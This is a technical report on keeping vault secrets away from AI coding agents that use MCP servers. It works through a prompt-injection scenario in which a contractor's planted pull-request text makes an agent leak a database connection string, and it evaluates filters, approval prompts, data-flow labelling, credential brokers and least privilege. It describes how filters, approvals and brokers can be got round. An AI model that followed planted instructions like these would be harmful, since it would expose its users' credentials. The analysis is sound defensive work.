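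The guide doesn't report how often Prompt Shields catches attacks, but Anthropic has published figures for its own safeguards. It tested browser agents against an adaptive automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reports that an earlier version of the safeguards reduced the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 7.6%, and an improved version reduced it to 1.4%. The reduction was proportionally smaller for Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface, where attacks had succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt with safeguards and 78.6% without.

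Filters also block harmless text. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) compares the published results of several MCP defences. MindGuard caught 91.2% of attacks with 0.9% false alarms, but a looser setting raised false alarms to 38.9%. Another team's full set of defences reduced the share of tasks completed from 93.5% to 78.4%.

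Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance because most text is harmless. If 10 of 10,000 tool results contained an attack, a filter with MindGuard's better rates would catch about nine of them and raise about 90 false alarms.

### How scoring changed one defence's results

In a revised version of a preprint from April 2026, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş mainly examine their own defence, CASCADE. It checks text against rules and known examples, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. A language model can optionally review some of the unclear cases. They ran CASCADE on 5,000 texts, 3,479 of them attacks, and recorded every decision.

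To calculate how many attacks a defence catches, researchers have to decide whether a referral counts as a catch. The choice changed CASCADE's results drastically:

| Version | What counts as a catch | Attacks caught | Harmless texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the review model | Blocked or referred | 94.77% | 11.70% |
| Without the review model | Blocked only | 0.80% | 1.51% |
| With the review model | Blocked or referred | 94.77% | 11.70% |
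| With the review model | Blocked only | 42.28% | 4.73% |

Without the review model, CASCADE caught 95% of attacks if texts referred to a person count as caught. It wrongly blocked fewer than 2% of harmless texts, but only if referrals don't count as blocks, so the two figures can't be quoted together. It also referred 68.5% of all texts to a person, which few companies could afford. The review model reduced that share to 38.6% by blocking 1,492 texts that would otherwise have been referred, of which 1,443 were real attacks. This improvement doesn't appear in the catch rate if referrals already count as catches.

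The test texts also made CASCADE look better than it was. About two thirds of them began with a fixed introduction, and attacks had different introductions from harmless texts. A rule that checked only the introductions caught 72.84% of attacks with no false alarms and did better than a set of 93 detection patterns. On texts without introductions, with duplicates removed, CASCADE caught 85.84% of attacks and flagged 21.13% of harmless texts. These figures may still be too favorable, because its developers had access to the same texts while building it.

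Without the review model, CASCADE blocked 23 harmless texts. All of them had triggered a check meant for output, which the software was running on the start of the input. Most contained words such as "password" or "token", and one was a question about resetting a forgotten password. People who work with a vault use those words routinely, so the same mistake could make a vault server frustrating to use.

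Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş deserve credit for publishing results that contradict their own earlier description. Their audit covers one system and doesn't show that other defences have the same faults. Companies can still use it to ask vendors how many texts go to a person, how many harmless ones the filter blocks, and whether the test used texts the developers hadn't seen.

### Filters and persistent attackers

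An imperfect filter can still be useful. Suppose it stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, reducing the success rate from 1% to 0.1% per attempt. If the attempts are independent, the attacker then needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. The contractor can't open hundreds of strange pull requests without someone noticing, and each text the filter blocks can alert the company to what he is doing. Filters also stop crude attacks copied from the internet, and a company can often add one without changing what its agents do.

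Needing extra attempts is less of an obstacle to an attacker when they take little effort and nobody sees them. An outsider who can send false error reports to a company may be able to send thousands. If the retailer uses a commercial model and a commercial filter, an attacker may also be able to buy access to both and rewrite his text privately until it gets past them. The retailer then sees only the finished version and may have no earlier blocked attempts to warn it. Catch rates measured on a fixed set of texts, like CASCADE's, don't account for attackers who revise their text against the filter.

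OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. How much that matters depends on what a successful attack could do. For an agent that summarizes public news, one successful attack in a thousand attempts may be acceptable. At the retailer, a single success could give the contractor the customer database's connection string. A filter can only make this less likely, but a rule enforced outside the model can prevent it by removing the agent's access to the string.

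## Can approval prompts and data-flow rules stop a secret from leaving?

A company can let its agent keep using a vault and check the agent's calls as it works. A person can approve or refuse individual calls, or a program can track confidential data and block calls that would send it where outsiders can read it. Either check could have stopped the retailer's leak, but a person has to notice that something is wrong, and a program tends to block legitimate work too.

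### How a vault server asks for approval

MCP has a feature called elicitation, which lets a server pause a tool call and ask the user for confirmation or input. Since the July 2026 revision, a server can ask only in its reply to a call, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026). Suppose the retailer's developer asks her agent to fetch the test database's password:

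1. The model requests the secret-reading tool, and the host sends the call to the vault server.
2. The server replies that it needs input and includes a question for the user. The first call ends there.
3. The host shows the developer the question.
4. She accepts, declines or closes it without choosing.
5. The host sends the call again with her answer.
6. If she accepted, the server gets the password from the vault and returns it.

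Instead of remembering the first call, the server can give the host text that records the state of the request, which the host returns with the second call. The specification tells servers to assume that an attacker may have altered this text, and recommends tying the text to one user, one request and a short time limit. Without these checks, a compromised host might reuse an approval for the test password to fetch the live connection string.

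In the Azure MCP Server, reading or creating a secret "requires user consent", but Microsoft states no such requirement for listing secrets. The contractor's planted text could therefore get the model to list all 40 names before the developer saw a consent prompt. She would have one chance to stop the attack, when the model requested the live connection string.

An administrator can turn off the approval prompts with a startup option that Microsoft labels "Not recommended". Microsoft reserves the option for trusted, automated environments where nobody can answer, and warns against ever using it in production or with untrusted input. An agent that reviews pull requests automatically has nobody to answer the prompts, but it also reads untrusted input, so the warning applies. If the company follows this advice, the agent can't fetch secrets through the Azure server.

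### What the developer sees

The protocol largely leaves the design of the question to the host. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the host to show which server is requesting information and to let the user decline or cancel. The host should also make clear what information the server requests and why.

A vault server's approval prompt can name the vault and the secret, but it can't reliably give the reason for the request, because the server receives only the tool call. Microsoft's tool reference doesn't include the wording of Azure's prompt, so a company should check the wording before relying on the prompt.

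The wording of the question could decide whether the contractor succeeds. If it mentions the live customer database, the developer may wonder why a change to shipping costs needs it. If it mentions only "sensitive information", it looks just like the questions she says yes to for the two test secrets in every review.

The protocol's maintainers wrote that under the July revision a user is never prompted "out of nowhere", because every elicitation traces back to something the user "(or their agent)" started. This prevents a server from interrupting a user who has no call in progress, but it doesn't help against planted text, which works by getting the agent to start something.

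### Consent to a read and the value's next destination

The developer's answer covers a single call to the vault server. She may be right to accept, since the review needs the test password. If the pull request then makes the agent post the password in a comment, the vault server can't prompt her for approval, because that call goes to the code server.

The host could ask her again before it posts the comment. It can show her the text and the destination, so she has more information than when the agent read the secret. However, she expects a comment because she asked for a review. The password could be near the end of a long comment, or the agent could have encoded it so that it doesn't look like a password.

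An agent can also use the Azure server to send a secret out. Microsoft's *Azure.Mcp 2.0.2* gives sending emails and text messages as example requests. Microsoft describes elicitation as a check on tools that might expose sensitive information, but its examples are all types of confidential data and don't mention sending messages. Unless the host has its own approval rule, an agent might need consent to read a secret but not to email it.

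The specification's strict rules on sensitive information cover secrets that travel in the other direction, from the user to a server. Elicitation has two modes. In form mode, the host collects the user's answers and passes them to the server. In URL mode, the user enters the information on a web page, so it doesn't pass through the host. Servers must use URL mode, not form mode, to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials, and they must not send the credentials they obtain that way to the host.

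The elicitation rules keep a password that a developer types for a server out of the model's context, but they set no similar limit on passwords that a server returns as a tool result, which is how a vault secret reaches the model. A vault server could use URL mode when a developer creates a secret, so the model never receives the value. Microsoft's tool for creating secrets instead takes the value as an input.

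### Hosts that can't ask, and hosts that always accept

A host declares in each request whether it supports elicitation. If it doesn't, the server must not send a question, but the elicitation rules don't require it to refuse the call. For a vault server, refusing is the only safe choice, because otherwise an attacker could avoid the approval prompt by going through a host that doesn't support elicitation. Microsoft's tool reference doesn't specify what the Azure server does in this case. A company can find out by connecting a host without elicitation and requesting a dummy secret.

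Okta (2026), which sells sign-in software, describes another approach in a proposed change to its documentation. Its tools require confirmation before they delete users or groups. If the host doesn't support elicitation, the tool returns structured data instead of opening a dialog. In an ordinary tool call, this data would go to the model. If the model can then confirm the action itself, planted text might make it do so.

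Some hosts answer elicitations without involving the user. *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes two settings in OpenAI's command-line coding agent. One rejects every elicitation without showing it to the user, so a vault server that requires consent won't release anything. The other bypasses the agent's approvals and sandbox and accepts every elicitation. The server receives a normal acceptance and can't detect that no person gave it.

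Vaughan also describes a fault that made tool calls wait forever when another program used Codex as a server and couldn't respond to its requests. A proposed fix denies the request after 30 seconds. Denying by default is right for a vault, even though it inconveniences users who are away when a request arrives.

Software between the host and the server can also affect whether the questions reach the host. AWS's *Use elicitation with your AgentCore gateway* describes a gateway that forwards them, but with protocol versions before the July revision, this works only if the administrator has enabled sessions. A company that puts a gateway in front of its vault server should therefore test whether the questions still arrive.

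### Approval fatigue

People who approve many harmless requests may stop reading them. This problem, known as approval fatigue, could matter more than any technical weakness in elicitation. Manifold used automatic approval, and Maloyan and Namiot assumed careful users, so neither team tested how many people would catch a request like the contractor's.

Reading every approval prompt carefully is hard to keep up. Suppose the developer's agent reviews ten pull requests a day and reads two secrets for each. She gets 20 prompts a day, or about 5,000 in a working year, and "accept" is the right answer to nearly all of them. If she reads one in five carefully and always recognizes an attack when she does, the contractor's request still gets past her 80% of the time.

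If the developer declines, the contractor's planted text can make the model request the secret again, and the server will ask the developer again. Model Context Protocol also allows a server to repeat a question until it has the information it needs. The previous version of the protocol's *Elicitation* rules recommended that hosts limit the rate of requests, but the matching list in the July revision omits this. A host could still set a limit, or stop the task when a user declines to release a secret.

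Approval prompts probably work better when they are rare. If the retailer required approval only for live secrets, the developer might see a few prompts a month, and one during a routine code review would stand out. For frequent calls, an automated check is better because a person would tire of reviewing them.

### How labels follow confidential data

A program can check where data goes if it knows which data is confidential. Under information flow control, software attaches labels to data and carries them over to anything made from it. One label records whether the data is confidential, and another whether it comes from a trusted source. When software combines several pieces of data, the result gets its labels by two rules:

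- **The result is confidential if any input is confidential.**
- **The result is trusted only if every input is trusted.**

Suppose the retailer's agent reads the contractor's pull request, fetches the test database's password and writes a comment. The labels are then:

| Data | Confidential? | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Test database password | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor's pull request | No | No |
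| Comment written after reading both | Yes | No |

The retailer routes all tool calls through a gateway, a program between the host and the MCP servers. It configures the gateway to stop confidential data from going anywhere that people without vault access can read. The contractor can read comments on his pull request, so the gateway blocks this one.

The gateway refuses the comment because the model had read the password before writing it, whether or not the gateway can find the password in the text. Encoding the password or splitting it across several comments therefore doesn't help the contractor.

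The trust label allows a different rule, under which an agent that has read untrusted text can't open the vault. This blocks the attack before the password enters the context and the conversation history.

### Why the labels spread too widely

Suppose the pull request contains no planted text. The agent tests the change, finds a rounding error and writes a comment about it. The table of labels is the same, because the model has still read the password and a stranger's text. The gateway blocks this comment too, although it contains nothing secret.

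In an ordinary program, a developer can often trace a value from one variable to another and confirm that a password never reached a comment the program posts. With a language model, nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a sentence, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Once an agent reads a secret, everything it writes afterward in that session should therefore be treated as confidential.

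The retailer could let a person release individual comments, but that brings back the approval prompts. It could also allow a few fixed messages, such as "tests passed" and "tests failed", since an attacker can leak very little information through a choice between two messages. With fixed messages, though, the developer would lose the explanation of the rounding error, which is the useful part of the review.

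Splitting the work between two agents loses less. One agent runs the tests with the secrets and can send out only the fixed messages. The other reads the code and writes the review, and has no access to the vault. This works for a code review because most comments depend on the code, but it wouldn't suit a task that needs the secret at every step.

### SAMOS labels the tools

SAMOS is a gateway for MCP that Grigoris Ntousakis designed at Brown University. Ntousakis argues in a master's thesis, *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (2026), that labelling every piece of data is hard to do at scale, so SAMOS labels tools instead. The tool's developer or the company's administrator gives each tool a high or low level for the confidentiality of what it reads, and another for the places it writes to. The gateway also keeps one level for the whole session, which usually starts low and changes as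 the agent uses tools.

Ntousakis applies the design to a known attack on GitHub's official MCP server, in which a planted issue in a public project makes an agent publish information from the user's private projects. SAMOS assigns the session a low level when the agent reads the public issues. When the agent then tries to read a private project, the gateway blocks the request, so no private data enters the context.

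The same rule would stop the contractor if the retailer gave the pull-request tool a low level and the secret-reading tool a high one. It would also stop the agent from fetching the test passwords for an honest review, since the agent has to read a pull request before testing it. If a task always needs both outside text and a secret, SAMOS in this form lets the agent read only one of them. Ntousakis suggests using a separate session and agent when a confidential task needs public information.

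Reversing the order could also leak the password. The thesis describes each tool call as updating the session's level, but it doesn't specify whether a public read can lower the level after a private one. If it can, an agent could fetch the test password, read the pull request and then post the password as if the session were public. To prevent this, the session would have to stay at the higher level.

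Labels on tools are also too coarse when one tool handles several kinds of data. GitHub's file-reading tool opens both public and private projects, so no single level fits it. Ntousakis proposes having the tool report the level of each file it reads, or splitting it into a public tool and a private one. A vault's reading tool has the same problem if the retailer wants different rules for test and live secrets.

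SAMOS relies on the tools behaving correctly and on people writing the labels by hand. It can check only the calls that pass through the gateway, so it can't stop a program that contacts the vault directly.

According to Ntousakis, SAMOS blocks the GitHub attack while preserving the server's original functionality. His only evidence is this case study. He doesn't report a benchmark or measure how many ordinary tasks agents complete with the gateway in place. The gateway could reduce functionality more or less than fully isolating the servers, an effect Maloyan and Namiot measured, but it probably causes some loss for agents that read both public and private data.

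### CaMeL separates the plan from the text

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) avoids some of this spreading by dividing the work among separate parts. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the three parts. A privileged model writes a plan from the user's request. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the security rules before every tool call.

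In the retailer's case, the privileged model would write the plan from the developer's request alone. The plan might be to fetch the pull request, run the tests with the two test secrets, have the quarantined model review the code, and then post the review. The contractor's text would reach only the quarantined model, so it couldn't add a step that reads the live connection string.

The interpreter holds the password and the review as separate values. If the quarantined model never receives the password, its review doesn't get the confidential label, and the interpreter can post the review. If a step combines the two, the result gets both sets of labels, as it would in SAMOS.

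The contractor can still influence what the quarantined model writes. He might get it to call a dangerous change safe, and CaMeL would post that false review because posting it breaks no data-flow rule. The design is also awkward for tasks whose next step depends on the text, such as following a bug report's instructions for reproducing an error. The privileged model can't plan those steps without knowing what the report contains.

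*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks and attacks for agents, while maintaining "comparable task performance". This is much stronger evidence than a single case study. But "comparable" could mean agents complete noticeably fewer tasks, and AgentDojo's results may not carry over to work with a vault. The result also depends on the rules people write for the interpreter, so CaMeL would let secrets through in comments if the retailer's rules allowed it.

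FIDES, another system that Ntousakis describes, works on the software that plans the tool calls. It can keep selected tool results out of the agent's memory, so their labels don't spread to everything the agent does afterwards. CaMeL and FIDES require a company to change how its agent works. SAMOS requires less change, because the company only has to replace the real servers with the gateway in the host's configuration.

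### Lists of permitted destinations

A company can also list the places its tools may contact and block everything else. SAMOS has an optional setting that lets an administrator do this for a tool by network address or domain name. Ntousakis suggests turning such settings into restrictions on the container, the isolated environment in which the server runs. For example, a tool that only adds numbers would get no network access.

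A list of allowed destinations doesn't depend on labels, so it still works if someone mislabels a tool. If the company enforces the list on the network, it can also block connections to unlisted destinations from programs that bypass the gateway. An attacker who gets an agent to run such a program couldn't send the secret directly to his own server unless that server was on the list.

The entries have to be narrow, however. Microsoft's network guidance for the Azure MCP Server gives patterns that cover whole services, such as one that matches every address in Azure's blob storage. An attacker can rent storage there too, so a list with that entry would let the agent upload a secret to the attacker's account. The retailer should list the addresses of its own storage accounts instead.

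Even a narrow list of allowed addresses wouldn't have stopped the contractor, or Guan's attack on GitHub's Copilot Agent, because both used a code-hosting service that the agent has to reach. The retailer would need rules about who can read each project or channel within the service, and would have to update them whenever someone joined or left.

A stricter rule pairs each secret with its permitted destinations:

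| Secret | Permitted destination |
|---|---|
| Test database password | The test database |
| Payment provider's test key | The provider's test system |
| All other secrets | None |

A gateway that labels whole sessions would still block the review comment under this rule, because the agent has read the test password and the comment isn't going to the test database. An interpreter like CaMeL's could send the password to the database and the code review to the contractor. The retailer would still need an exception for the test results, because the agent obtained them by using the password.

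## Can an agent use a secret without seeing it?

An agent can use a secret it never sees if another program, called a credential broker, adds the secret to the agent's requests. The retailer's agent needs the payment provider's test key only to make test payments, and the provider will accept those payments no matter which program attached the key.

If the contractor's planted text then includes an instruction to post the key, the model can't follow it because it doesn't have the key. But the text can still cause the agent to send harmful requests, and the broker may add the key to those too.

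### How a credential broker handles a request

Suppose the retailer moves the payment key to a broker and the agent has to run a test payment:

1. Beforehand, an administrator sets up a connection in the broker. It has a name, the provider's address, the key and a rule for where in a request the key belongs.
2. The model names the connection and supplies the details of the payment, but no key.
3. The broker checks that the request is going to the address the administrator set.
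4. The broker adds the key and sends the request.
5. The provider replies to the broker, which returns only the response to the agent.

The third step has to use the request's real destination rather than one supplied by the model. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) takes this idea from passkeys, which protect people from fake websites by having trusted software identify the site instead of relying on a person who might be fooled.

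An MCP server that holds its own key works like a simple broker, as long as its developer keeps the key away from the model. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?* describes developers who make the key one of a tool's inputs and put its value in the model's instructions so that the model can fill it in. Developers can fix this by removing the input and having the tool's code fetch the key after the model calls the tool.

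Other brokers sit between the agent and the network. Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works* describes a product that gives the agent a placeholder instead of the real key. The broker decrypts the agent's outgoing web request, replaces the placeholder with the key and encrypts the request again. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that runs a broker in a separate container beside each agent. The deployment also limits how many requests the agent sends, how large they are and where they go.

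Infisical says that all of an agent's calls ultimately use HTTP, the protocol for web requests, but many databases use their own protocols. So the retailer could use a broker like Infisical's for its payment key, but might need something else for the test database's password, such as an MCP server that opens the database connection itself.

### Managed identities and short-lived tokens

The retailer may be able to get rid of the database password. Microsoft's *MCP01*, a guide to credential risks in MCP, recommends a managed identity as the default for MCP servers hosted in Azure. The server can then sign in to the database without a password. The guide recommends Key Vault only for secrets that a company can't avoid, such as keys for services outside Azure. The payment key is one of these.

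However, any program on the machine can request the identity's token, as on a build runner, so the MCP server for the database should run on a different machine from the one where the agent runs commands.

Short-lived tokens are also an alternative to a broker that forwards every request. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, compares three ways to give an agent access:

| What the agent receives | Main advantage | Main weakness |
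|---|---|---|
| Only the service's response | The agent never holds a credential | Every call goes through the broker, which can slow down or fail |
| A token that lasts seconds or minutes | The agent calls the service directly | The service has to support such tokens |
| The real secret, which the broker revokes afterwards | It works with any service | The secret stays valid if revocation fails |

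Hartman recommends the second for most services and discourages the third. His document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is not an adopted standard.

The first option is safer for an agent that reads strangers' text. A contractor watching his pull request could use a leaked token before it expires. Hartman reduces this risk by tying each token to a private key that the agent holds, so a stolen token is useless without that key. However, planted text can still make the agent itself use the token.

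### Secrets injected into a running program

Sometimes a program needs to hold the secret itself. For example, when the retailer's agent tests a change to the website, the website's code may open its own connection to the test database. The secret can go straight to the website's code, while the agent only starts it.

The password manager 1Password lets developers give a program secrets without writing them to disk. It creates what looks like an ordinary settings file. When a program opens the file, 1Password asks the user for approval and passes the secrets to the program.

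This keeps secrets out of stored files, but the agent may still be able to read them. According to 1Password, once the user approves a read, any program can read the file until 1Password locks or the user disables it. A coding agent that can run commands could therefore open the file and bring the secrets into its context.

1Password has described the protection more strongly elsewhere. In *Remove MCP support*, a forum thread started by glyph, a user objected that any secret shown to a model also reaches the model provider's logs. A 1Password community manager replied that the software injects values "directly into the authorized process" and that the model never receives them. That is true of 1Password's MCP server, but the settings file does not restrict the values to one process.

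The approval prompt may not help much either. eve.gd's *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) is a first-hand account of using this setup, and it raises the concern that the user might approve a request from the agent while believing it came from his application.

Even if the agent can't open the file, it often writes the program that reads it. Planted text could make the agent add a line that prints the password to a test log, which the agent then reads. To prevent this, the retailer would have to run the program where the agent can't inspect it and limit the output it returns to the agent.

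### Sixteen probes of a commercial broker

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested whether code run by an agent could find a secret held by their company's own broker, Corvic Security Vault. The broker gives the agent's code the names of its connections, which Corvic calls connectors, and adds each connector's credential to requests for that connector's address.

They ran two experiments, one with a connector for FRED, a US economic data service, and one with a connector for GitHub. They used 16 probes in seven groups and set the expected result of each probe in advance. Five probes tested whether credentials stayed tied to the right address, and one tested whether a permitted call worked. The other five groups had two probes each and covered environment variables, files, the code's view of its own requests, unrelated services and cloud metadata.

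As a positive control, the code called GitHub without supplying a credential. The call succeeded as a signed-in user, so the broker must have added a credential. Without this control, a secure broker would have looked the same as a sandbox with no network connection.

For the negative controls, the code contacted services that shouldn't receive the credential. Three were echo services, which send back whatever they receive, and none returned a credential. OpenAI's API rejected the calls because they carried no credential, which shows that the broker hadn't attached the GitHub credential.

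The code also searched 20 environment variables and 12 places where programs commonly keep credentials but found none. Requests to Google's and Amazon's cloud metadata services got no answer within six seconds, so the code couldn't obtain a cloud identity that way.

All 16 probes met their security expectations, but the FRED connector didn't work. FRED expects its key in the web address, but the connector was set up to send it in a header, so FRED rejected the request. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately, as a functional failure rather than a security failure.

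The failure also slightly weakens the first experiment. The FRED connector never made a successful authenticated call, so we can't be sure the broker was attaching its key to any request. The fact that the key didn't appear at the echo services is therefore weaker evidence than in the GitHub experiment, which had both kinds of control.

Sixteen chosen probes can't show how often such a broker fails. Kenney and colleagues didn't test the broker against redirects to other addresses, a permitted service that an attacker had taken over, or planted instructions. They name a standard injection benchmark as the most valuable next step.

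### Risks that remain in Corvic's own assessment

Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after adding the broker. They gave each threat from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplied the two:

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
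| Connector with too many privileges | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are expert judgements by people who work for the vendor, not measurements, so a fall from 25 to 12 doesn't mean that the risk of injection has halved. The lowest score for pasted secrets is also based on the assumption that people stop pasting them. They can still do so even though a broker makes it unnecessary.

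Even so, the ratings give a fairly honest picture of the product's limits. The two highest remaining scores are for over-privileged connectors and indirect injection. A broker hides a token but doesn't reduce what the token can do, and planted text can still affect which calls the agent makes.

### Should an MCP server ever return a secret?

1Password and Microsoft give different answers. In July 2025, Srinivas (2025), in *Securing the agentic future*, wrote that 1Password would not use MCP to expose raw credentials. He gave four reasons:

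- 1Password wants secrets to stay safe even if a system is compromised, and he argues that delivery through an MCP server can't meet that standard.
- An agent's behaviour is unpredictable, whereas the release of a credential should follow fixed rules.
- Planted instructions can make an agent leak a secret in its context.
- Nobody can reliably take a secret back once it has entered the context.

1Password's current MCP server follows this policy. According to 1Password, an agent can list the names of stored variables, add new ones and create the settings files described above, but the server can't return stored values "even if an agent requests them". In May 2026, 1Password made the server available in OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

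Microsoft's Azure server returns a secret's value once the developer consents. There is a reasonable case for this, partly because the developer already has permission to read the secret and could copy it from Azure's website. If the server refused, she might paste the secret into the chat or let the agent run Azure's command-line tool, where the server's consent prompt wouldn't appear. A general reading tool also works for jobs its designers didn't foresee.

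Srinivas's last two objections still apply after she consents. Unlike a person who copies a password from a website, the model may be reading a stranger's instructions at the same time.

The companies' positions are closer than they first appear. DePriest (2025) says in *The security principles guiding 1Password’s approach to AI* that raw credentials should never enter a model's context. However, 1Password's *AI is changing the IDE* adds "without explicit authorization", which would allow something like Microsoft's consent prompt. Srinivas also says that when a credential must be delivered, it should be short-lived, revocable and limited to the least privilege, with a record of each access.

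Malnick (2026), in *1Password Credential Broker is now in public preview*, describes a product that checks the identity of an automated job, then delivers an approved credential, which the job holds while it runs. This is safer than giving the job access to a whole vault, but the job still sees the secret, so despite its name the product isn't a credential broker in the sense used here.

Microsoft itself supports much of 1Password's argument, since it advises developers to keep secrets in tool results from reaching the model.

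### Do debugging, migration and rotation need the value?

The case for returning secrets would be strongest if agents couldn't do useful work without them. Debugging, migration and rotation are the obvious candidates.

When debugging, the agent usually needs to find out why a program can't sign in. The cause may be a missing variable, an expired secret or a wrong permission, and the agent can find all of these from names, dates and error messages. In Kenney and colleagues' FRED failure, for example, the error message and the connector's settings explained the problem without revealing the key. Kromhout van der Meer and Menke (2026) also say in *1Password is now a trusted access layer for OpenAI’s Codex* that developers can use Codex to troubleshoot access while the secrets stay in 1Password.

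Some faults are in the secret itself, such as a stray space or the wrong server name in a connection string. A trusted program could check for the space, or show the string with its password hidden. Such checks have to reveal very little. If an agent could test guesses at a password one character at a time, planted text could make it work out the whole password.

A script could migrate secrets to a vault without showing them to the model. It would read the old settings file, write its contents to the vault and report only the names it copied. Existing tools don't always work this way. *Use 1Password Developer Environments with Cursor* explains that the coding agent Cursor must read the plaintext values to import them. So although 1Password's server doesn't release stored secrets through MCP, new ones can still pass through the model during import. 1Password advises users to replace imported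 secrets that they had stored in plaintext, because copies may remain in places such as the agent's memory.

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for moving a secret between vaults. The program holding the secret encrypts it for a named recipient, so the agent can carry the encrypted package but can't open it.

To rotate a secret, the agent only has to start the process, and a trusted program can handle the new value at every step. Key Vault also supports automatic rotation. If a supplier issues keys only through its website, a person can copy the new one straight into the vault.

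None of the three tasks normally requires the model to see a secret. But companies have to build or buy programs that handle the secret for the model, while a tool that returns the value works immediately. Microsoft's design is therefore convenient for a rare job with a test secret, but convenience is a weak reason to keep the tool available when an agent reads outside text.

### Harmful calls that the broker allows

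Suppose the retailer also gives its agent a brokered connection to the live customer database. The contractor can no longer steal the connection string, but his text could still make the agent request customer records and post them as a comment. The broker would add the credential because the request is going to the right database. The contractor could do this only while the agent had access, whereas a stolen string might work for months.

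An attacker who can run code beside the agent may also be able to use the broker directly. ZenML's *Credential proxy* describes a demonstration in which the agent can read the token that lets it use the broker. Planted text could make the agent send any request to a permitted service, though the agent still couldn't read the service's credential.

*Delegation Without Trust* presents a broker that checks each call against the agent's permissions without using a model. If one agent passes a task to another, it can pass on fewer permissions but not more. In the paper's tests, the broker blocked all four attacks that worked in the default setup, including a confused deputy and a stolen token. A hijacked agent can still make every call its own permissions allow.

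SUDP goes further by asking the user to approve a specific operation. The agent proposes the exact call, and the user reviews and signs it on a trusted device. The program that holds the secret then carries out only that call. At the retailer, approval for a test payment wouldn't cover a refund or a payment to another account. Yu and colleagues compared their protocol with four secret managers and credential proxies, and judged that none of them tied an approval to one operation.

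SUDP itself adds little delay. On a single machine with a simulated signing device, a call took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. A person would take far longer to read the request, and would face the same approval fatigue as with elicitation. SUDP therefore also allows standing approvals, but a broad one brings back much of the original risk.

### Destinations that send the secret back

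A broker returns the service's response to the agent, and that response may contain the secret. Infisical's demonstration shows this, apparently unintentionally. An administrator permits requests to Postman Echo, an echo service. Claude Code sends it a request containing only a placeholder, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real credential, and the service returns that credential in its reply.

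This is consistent with Kenney and colleagues' results, because their echo services weren't permitted destinations and so received no credential. Few companies would connect a broker to an echo service on purpose, but an ordinary service could have a test page or error message that repeats part of the request.

Placeholders carry another risk. Infisical says its broker can also replace a placeholder in the body of a request. If a company used that setting for a code-hosting service, planted text might make the agent write the placeholder in a comment, and the broker would replace it with the real secret, exposing the secret to anyone who can read the comment. A company should let the broker add a secret only where the service expects it. The broker can also search responses for exact copies of the secret before passing the responses to the agent.

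1Password faced a similar problem in a product that signs Claude in to websites. For a moment, the password is in the web page, where Claude could read it. According to 1Password, Claude stops reading the page until the form has been submitted or, if submission fails, until the software has cleared the password. 1Password accepts that it can't control what the website does with the password afterwards, or what Claude does once it is signed in.

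### Attacks on the broker

A broker gathers many secrets in one place, which makes it worth attacking. Hartman's example is LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' API keys and sends their requests to many AI providers. In March 2026, attackers added a credential-stealing program to LiteLLM's published packages. It collected API keys, cloud credentials and database passwords from machines running the compromised versions.

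Hartman's design splits the broker in two. One part decides whether to allow a request but can't access credentials, and the other issues credentials but can't make that decision. An attacker who takes over the first part could approve their own requests but wouldn't get the stored secrets.

SUDP encrypts stored secrets, and decrypting them requires a key from the user's signing device, so someone who copies the broker's storage can't read them. But the broker holds a secret in memory while using it, and only special hardware would protect the secret from an attacker who can read that memory.

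The broker also has to be isolated from the agent. Infisical notes that running both on one computer, as in its demonstration, provides no isolation. If the retailer installed a broker on the senior developer's laptop, an attacker whose planted text made her agent run a program might be able to read the broker's files or memory. If the broker ran on a separate machine, the program could only send it requests, and an administrator could cut off that access without replacing every secret.

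## How narrow can an agent's access to the vault be made?

An agent that follows a planted instruction can fetch only the secrets its identity has permission to read. A company can therefore limit a leak in advance by cutting those permissions, even if the model follows every instruction it meets. Security engineers call this rule least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

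For a vault, we can measure the distance from the rule by subtraction:

**excess secrets = reachable secrets − needed secrets**

The number of excess secrets depends on whose job we consider. The retailer's senior developer can read 40 secrets because she repairs live systems, so she may have no excess. Her agent reviews and tests pull requests, which requires two secrets. Because it signs in as her, it can read all 40, so 38 are excess.

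### An identity for the agent

While the agent shares the developer's account, the retailer can't revoke its access to the 38 secrets without also revoking hers, so it has to give the agent its own identity. A separate identity doesn't by itself reduce the number of secrets the agent can access, because an administrator in a hurry may give it the developer's role.

The obvious choice for the vault server is a managed identity, which Azure normally provides only to programs that run in Azure. On the developer's laptop, the server would instead need an application account with a certificate or password, which someone has to protect and renew. Moving the server and the tests to a hosted machine avoids this.

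A separate identity can also give people access they lack. For example, a junior developer whose own account can't open the two test secrets could reach them through the agent. That is probably acceptable for test secrets, but for more valuable ones, the server should also check the permissions of the person who started the task.

### Roles that reveal names but not values

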